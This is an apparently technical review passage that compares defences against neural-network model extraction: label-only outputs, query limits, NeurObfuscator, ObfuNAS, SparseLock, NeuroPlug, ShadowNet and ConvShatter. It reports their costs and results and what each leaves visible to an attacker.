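A service can defend itself by returning labels instead of probabilities, or by rounding the probabilities. How much this helps against the attribute classifier depends on the images the attacker submits. Oh and colleagues found that returning only the most likely digit reduced the classifier's average accuracy with ordinary images from 73.4% to 39.5%, close to the 34.9% expected from guessing. But the image designed to reveal kernel size still worked with a single returned label.

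Labels were also more revealing when Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of attack on networks that classify small photographs. The attacker, choosing among six well-known designs, was correct 93.8% of the time with probabilities and 67.4% with labels alone, which is four times the rate for guessing. A likely reason is that these networks were only about 73% accurate, so their labels differed from one another more often than those of the digit-classifying networks. Hiding the probabilities may therefore protect a very accurate network better than a less accurate one.

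Oh and colleagues did not test rounding, but they showed that an attacker does not need exact probabilities, because a ranking of the digits alone gave an average accuracy of 69.7%. Rounding could still hide more than releasing only the ranking would. If a network is 99.9% sure of its answer, rounding to two decimal places turns all the other probabilities into zero and removes their order.

With the scores hidden, the exact attack still recovered the architecture of the simpler test networks from labels. Rounding the scores probably would not stop the attack either, since the highest rounded score still shows the label unless rounding makes it equal to another score. Lower precision inside the network might be a bigger obstacle, because the output would then change in small steps that could hide the critical points. Liu, Ma and colleagues did not test this against the recovery of convolution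 settings, and neither did the other studies here.

Changing a published plot is a similar defence. Zhang and colleagues added noise to the dots in t-SNE plots, or kept only the largest of the values used to make the plots. Both changes made their attack much less accurate while keeping the plots useful. An attacker who knew about the changes could still adapt and get around them.

### Limiting and checking queries

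A limit on queries would have to be extremely strict to stop the attribute classifier. The classifier reaches most of its accuracy with 100 queries, and the gains from further queries level off at around 500, which ordinary customers may well send.

The exact attack is much easier to slow down. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, recovering the small network's architecture would take seven months (214,000 queries), and recovering both its architecture and weights would take four years (1.46 million queries). An attacker with many accounts could go faster. If the model runs on the attacker's own device, the developer may have no practical way to enforce a limit.

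A service could also look for unusual inputs. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their designed images are easier to detect than ordinary digits, so an attacker must choose between accuracy and secrecy. The exact attack may also be easy to detect, because it sends many nearly identical inputs. None of these studies measured how often a service would catch such queries or how often it would wrongly block a customer.

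Defences against cryptanalytic attacks have only begun to appear. AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* announces one that protects a network's parameters. Shen and colleagues list defences against architecture recovery as future work. A defence for parameters would also hide the layer settings if it stopped the attacker from calculating the vectors. If it disrupted only a later step, the attacker could still read the kernel size, stride and padding from the vectors.

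## Tests of defences that disguise layer shapes during execution

ModelObfuscator and DynaMO, which disguise phone models, change what an attacker finds in a model's file or weights, but the real layers keep their sizes when the model runs. Other defences change the processor's work so that an attacker who records it gets the wrong layer sizes or too many possible ones.

### What encryption leaves visible

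The attacks on accelerators showed that encrypting a network's data hides the values but not how much data the chip moves or in what order.

In their NeuroPlug paper, Shrivastava and Sarangi list four things that memory traffic reveals: how much data the chip moves, how often it reads the same data, how much other traffic passes between writing a value and reading it back, and how long the work takes. For example, repeated reads of an input give a clue to the number of filters, because the chip needs the same input for each filter.

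Hardware can also disguise the addresses, using a technique called oblivious RAM. Li, He and colleagues (2021) rejected this approach in *NeurObfuscator* because it slows the chip considerably and does not help devices already in use. Their defence needs only software.

Power and radio measurements pose a similar problem. One common protection, masking, combines each value with a random number and removes that number after the calculation. In their survey, Mohammadi and colleagues explain that this makes the measurements statistically independent of the values. Masking therefore protects weights, but it doesn't disguise the work of computing the layer. For that, they suggest shuffling the order of neurons or filters, or adding dummy operations, both of which take extra time.

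### Changing a layer without changing its answers

NeurObfuscator rewrites a network before it runs on a GPU, so that the network gives the same outputs but performs different steps. The tool can make eight kinds of change, of which kernel widening most directly affects a layer's hyperparameters.

A 1 × 1 filter has one weight per input channel. NeurObfuscator puts each weight in the centre of a 3 × 3 grid, fills the other eight places with zeros, and adds a ring of zeros around the input so that the output keeps its size. If the weight is 5 and the pixel beneath it is 2, the original and enlarged filters both give 10, because the enlarged filter multiplies the neighbouring pixels by zero. But a layer with 64 input channels and 64 filters now has 36,864 weights instead of 4,096, and an observer who measured it perfectly would conclude that its kernel size was 3 × 3.

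Layer deepening inserts a convolution that copies its input. In the simplest version, each 1 × 1 filter has a weight of one for a single channel and zero for the rest. (The paper's formula swaps the ones and zeros, apparently by mistake.) The new layer can have its own ReLU activation, since applying ReLU a second time changes nothing.

Layer skipping, despite its name, also adds a layer. The added layer's weights are all zero, so it outputs only zeros, which the network adds to its existing data.

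NeurObfuscator can also duplicate some of a layer's filters and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, split a layer into two or four smaller ones, or add zeros to a layer's output. Its two remaining methods change how the compiler merges steps and how it divides a layer's work on the GPU.

Most of these changes are expensive for the layer concerned:

| Change to one convolution | Added running time |
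|---|---|
| Run its activation and normalisation as separate steps | 14–15% |
| Split it into two | 21–27% |
| Split it into four | 38–49% |
| Add a copying layer | 39–89% |
| Add a layer of zeros | 70–130% |

Changing every layer in this way would make the network too slow. The developer therefore sets a limit on running time, and NeurObfuscator searches for the combination of changes that stays within it and causes a simulated attacker to make the most errors.

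### NeurObfuscator's results at a 2% slowdown

Li and colleagues based their simulated attacker on DeepSniffer, which predicts the order of a network's layers from GPU measurements. They trained its predictors on thousands of randomly generated networks and gave it exact measurements, which a real attacker would not have. The attacker's error rate on undisguised networks was at most 1.3% when it had access to running times, memory traffic and cache activity.

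With a 2% slowdown, the error rate for ResNet-18 rose to 244%, meaning that it would take 44 corrections to turn the predicted list of layers into the original one. Some of these errors may be correct readings of the disguised network, because the score counts every difference from the original, including layers that NeurObfuscator added. The developer still benefits if the attacker wants the original design.

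The test of layer dimensions was much narrower. It used one VGG-19 layer, with 64 input channels and 128 filters, and a predictor trained on about 50,000 recordings of convolutions. When the disguise slowed this layer by 2%, the predictor estimated 207 input channels and 93 filters.

The team left kernel size, stride and padding out of this test because they rarely change. The result is good evidence that NeurObfuscator can hide channel counts from this predictor, but it doesn't show whether kernel widening hides the kernel size. Widening was also usually too slow to be useful, except in the network's first layer, where going from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 added only 5% to the running time.

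The most effective single change altered how the GPU divides up a layer's work. In some trials it caused large prediction errors while slowing execution by 1%. It doesn't alter the layer's shape, so the predictor presumably went wrong because it had learned patterns specific to the usual version of the code. Li and colleagues do not mention training any predictor on disguised networks, so their results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

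### A disguise can be better than the original

Li and colleagues left open how accurate a network would be if a thief trained the disguised design. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) took up this question in *ObfuNAS* and found that a disguise chosen only to differ from the original design can give the thief a more accurate network. In their example, the original network classifies 77.2% of small photographs correctly, while the disguised design reaches 93.02% after training.

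This is an extreme case, since few companies would protect a network so much worse than others in the same public collection. But the objection holds for anyone who mainly worries that a competitor will copy the design and train it.

ObfuNAS therefore looks for the disguise that gives the thief the least accurate network, within a limit on added computation. Like NeurObfuscator, it uses wider layers, extra layers and larger kernels. It can also replace average pooling with an equivalent convolution (four weights of ¼ for a 2 × 2 window), or add connections whose contribution is multiplied by zero. The owner's weights make these additions harmless, but a thief who has only the architecture must train them with the rest of the network, which makes training harder.

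The researchers assume that the attacker recovers the disguised architecture perfectly, has none of the weights, and can train a network as well as the owner can. This test is demanding in one respect, because measurement errors cannot help the defence, but the attacker does not try to undo the disguise.

At best, disguising the layer shapes lowered the thief's accuracy by 2.6% and added 14% more computation. Many thieves would accept that loss, which suggests that the benefit of obfuscating an architecture can be small. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), by contrast, calls architecture obfuscation particularly effective for protecting private designs, though it notes that the overhead may be higher than for other methods.

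For an attacker who is after the owner's weights, accuracy matters less than getting the right layers, which is closer to what NeurObfuscator measures.

### The case against adding work

Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that widening, deepening and splitting layers gives the attacker a longer list of candidates but leaves the most informative patterns in place. The chip still reads inputs repeatedly, writes each layer's output, and reads it back for the next layer.

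They also object that added work is only noise on top of a fixed amount of real work. By their account, an attacker can average out much of the noise over many runs, get any constants built into the chip from an insider, and use knowledge of other networks to rule out implausible layer sizes. They report using these three approaches to break six earlier defences, including NeurObfuscator and ObfuNAS, in at most 60,000 runs, which they estimate would take up to ten hours on a real chip.

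The objection is strongest against defences that write dummy data and never read it again, because such writes are easy to spot. Its force against NeurObfuscator is less clear, because the paper's example treats the added traffic as one fixed amount that an insider could leak, whereas NeurObfuscator chooses a different mix of changes for each network. The paper also gives no figures for the kernel sizes or filter counts recovered from a disguised network, and its researchers had a rival defence to promote.

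### Compression and fixed-size bins

Shrivastava and Sarangi's own defences, SparseLock and NeuroPlug, change the accelerator instead of the network. Both compress the data before it leaves the chip and move it in packages of equal size.

The accelerator already processes feature maps and weights in small blocks called tiles. In Shrivastava and Sarangi's earlier design, SparseLock, the chip compresses and encrypts each tile and packs the tiles into 60-kilobyte bins. It always reads and writes a whole bin, even if part of it is padding. A table that the attacker cannot read records where each tile is. The chip also keeps each layer's output in its own memory for a while, which disrupts the pattern of writes and later reads that marks the boundary between layers.

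An observer can still count the bins, but the count depends on how well the data compressed. For example, a feature map of 43,264 values compressed to a quarter of its size takes as much space as one of 108,160 values compressed to a tenth. In the networks the researchers examined, compression shrank data by a factor of 1.5 to 40.

The bins also protect against HuffDuff, the attack that finds filter sizes from small changes in the number of non-zero values, because a few extra values will rarely fill another bin. According to Shrivastava and Sarangi, HuffDuff narrows VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to between 40 and 70 candidates, and SparseLock raises the number to more than 10⁹⁶ for each network. They tried to run HuffDuff against SparseLock and failed, but do not describe adapting the attack to the defence.

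NeuroPlug, from 2024, adds further protection:

- It leaves a varying amount of space empty in each bin. The numbers that control this come with the encrypted model, so the owner can change them and there is no constant in the hardware to leak.
- The chip takes the same time to process every bin.
- The chip stores each feature map as one long line of tiles, which it reads and writes only once. This removes the repeated reads.
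- It mixes dummy data into the first layer's tiles before compression, because an attacker who chose the input image could otherwise estimate how well it compresses.

An attacker can still detect a shortcut between distant layers because the chip has to read an older feature map again, but the researchers expect the shortcut's starting point to be hard to find.

### How much the bins hide and cost

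The table combines results from the two papers because they report the same test on several defences. It shows the correlation between what the attacker observed and the layers' hidden settings, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers describe DNNCloak, an earlier defence, as combining dummy traffic, partial encryption and on-chip storage.

| Defence | Amount of memory traffic | Distance between write and read |
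|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.959 | 0.807 |
| DNNCloak | 0.923 | 0.781 |
| SparseLock | 0.566 | 0.400 |
| NeuroPlug | 0.243 | 0.289 |
| Random data | 0.211 | 0.298 |

By this measure, NeuroPlug's traffic reveals hardly more to an attacker than random data would, while SparseLock still leaks a fair amount. NeuroPlug's advantage is less clear on other measures. SparseLock does better than NeuroPlug on mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, for the distance between write and read. DNNCloak does slightly better than NeuroPlug on Fisher information for memory traffic.

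The researchers also estimated how many networks an attacker would have to consider after removing as much noise as possible and discarding unusual layer sizes. For VGG-16, NeuroPlug left about 10⁷⁰ candidates. The same amount of added noise without compression left about 10²⁶, so compression accounts for much of the protection. The attacker cannot check one layer at a time, so testing a guess requires training a complete network. The nine best guesses that the researchers trained were 10–20% accurate, about the same as randomly generated networks.

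These numbers come from simulated memory traffic and depend on what the attacker is assumed to know about compression in similar networks. NeuroPlug's attacker knows the chip's design and lacks only the secret numbers, which makes this a better test than NeurObfuscator's. But the designers ran the attacks themselves, and they did not consider power, heat or radio measurements.

Both defences appear to slow the accelerator less than they do because they also use compression. SparseLock ran 1.7 times as fast as an unprotected accelerator without compression, but an accelerator with the same compression and no bins ran 2.5 times as fast as that baseline. The protection therefore reduced speed by about a third. NeuroPlug is probably slower than SparseLock, since it was 15% faster than DNNCloak, while SparseLock was 47% faster.

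Both defences need a new chip. NeuroPlug's extra circuits and memory add about 1.6 square millimetres to an accelerator of only 5.5 square millimetres, though the researchers call this modest.

### Convolutions outside the secure area

A phone's trusted execution environment could in principle hide everything by running the whole network, but it usually has too little memory. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) used a development board where programs in the secure area had 14 megabytes of memory, while AlexNet needs 242. The secure area also cannot use the GPU.

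ShadowNet therefore runs the convolutions and fully connected layers on the GPU, outside the secure area, and keeps the activation functions and pooling inside. It disguises the weights by multiplying each filter by a secret number and adding a random filter. If the true output is 6, the secret number is 3 and the random filter's output is 4, the GPU produces 3 × 6 + 4 = 22. The secure area then subtracts 4 and divides by 3 to recover 6.

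The GPU also has to calculate the random filters' outputs, so ShadowNet shuffles these filters among the disguised ones. A layer with 64 filters might get 12 random ones, each disguising several real filters. The secure area also adds fresh random numbers to the feature maps before the GPU sees them and removes their effect afterwards.

This hides the values of the weights and of the feature maps between layers, but little about their shape. In one of the paper's examples, a weight array of 1 × 1 × 32 × 64 becomes 1 × 1 × 32 × 76, which raises the apparent filter count but leaves the kernel size and the number of input channels unchanged. For depthwise convolutions, ShadowNet shuffles and rescales the channels without adding any, so the weight shape stays the same. Sun and colleagues accept this kind of leak and explicitly allow the attacker to learn the number and type of layers outside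 the secure area.

On the board's ordinary processor, ShadowNet increased running time by 61% for AlexNet and 221% for ResNet-44. The added time was 48 to 284 milliseconds per image, which may be acceptable for classifying a single photograph but would matter for video. The prototype does not support models that store weights as 8-bit integers, as many models on phones do.

Computing entirely on encrypted data would avoid the need for a secure area, but Sun and colleagues cite a time of about 570 seconds per image on a PC for CryptoNets, which works this way.

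### Later attacks on the disguised weights

Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how ShadowNet worked, copied the disguised weights into a new network and trained the remaining layers. This network did worse than one with random numbers in place of the copied weights, so the disguise seemed to work.

A later, more successful attack undoes a simple disguise by using the resemblance between private and public weights, which remains because developers often adapt a public network. *MirageNet* compares several defences against attacks of this kind. It scores each defence by dividing the accuracy of the attacker's copy by that of a copy made from queries alone, so a defence that hides the weights completely should score about 1.

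| Defence | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.60 |
| ShadowNet | 1.95 |
| GroupCover | 1.14 |
| ConvShatter | 0.56 |

ShadowNet's disguised weights still helped the attacker a great deal. GroupCover, a 2024 scheme that also uses a secure area to disguise weights, gave the attacker much less help. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list architecture extraction among the threats that GroupCover addresses, but they describe only how it disguises weights.

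ConvShatter, *MirageNet*'s own method, shuffles channels and adds decoy filters. It also splits each filter into a remainder and a mixture of random filters shared across the layer. For example, it could split a weight of 7 into a remainder of 5 and half of a shared weight of 4. The GPU computes all the parts, and only the secure area has the information needed to combine them.

ConvShatter's score of 0.56 means the disguised weights misled the attacker. The score doesn't mean the model is safer than one an attacker can only query, because the attacker could ignore the weights and use queries alone. The paper acknowledges that a determined attacker with many queries may get close to that level.

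The attacker in these tests knows the protection scheme and the network's architecture, and has up to 10% of the training data. This is a sensible way to test the protection of weights, but the tests can't measure how well layer settings are hidden because the attacker already knows them. ConvShatter processed images at 71% of the speed of a plain combination of secure area and GPU, compared with 56% for GroupCover. The paper's abstract still has a placeholder next to its figure for the overhead saving, so the numbers may not be final.

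### How the defences compare

The table leaves out layer names, which file disguises such as ModelObfuscator's deal with.

| Defence | Hides | Leaves visible | Reported cost | Test against an attacker who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | Original layer order and channel counts | Repeated reads, writes followed by reads | 2% more time in the main tests | None by its designers; NeuroPlug's designers report breaking it |
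| ObfuNAS | Original architecture | The disguised architecture | 14% more computation | None by its designers; NeuroPlug's designers report breaking it |
| SparseLock | Values, element counts, much of the access order | Number of bins | About a third of the speed gained by compression; a new chip | An existing attack, with no reported adaptation |
| NeuroPlug | Values, element counts, repeated reads | Number of bins, existence of shortcuts | Extra circuits equal to 29% of the accelerator's area | Yes, in simulation |
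| ShadowNet | Values, exact filter count of ordinary convolutions | Kernel size, input channels, number and type of layers | 61–221% more time | Yes, but a later attack did much better |
| ConvShatter | Values, channel order, exact filter count | Kernel size | 29% lower speed | Yes, for weights only |

The reported slowdowns are hard to compare because the baselines differ. Shrivastava and Sarangi found NeurObfuscator's techniques on average 1.8 times slower than NeuroPlug, although NeurObfuscator's designers had reported a slowdown of only 2%. In the NeuroPlug tests, Shrivastava and Sarangi applied layer deepening, layer widening and kernel widening one at a time on a simulated accelerator, while NeurObfuscator's designers used a selected mixture on real GPUs.
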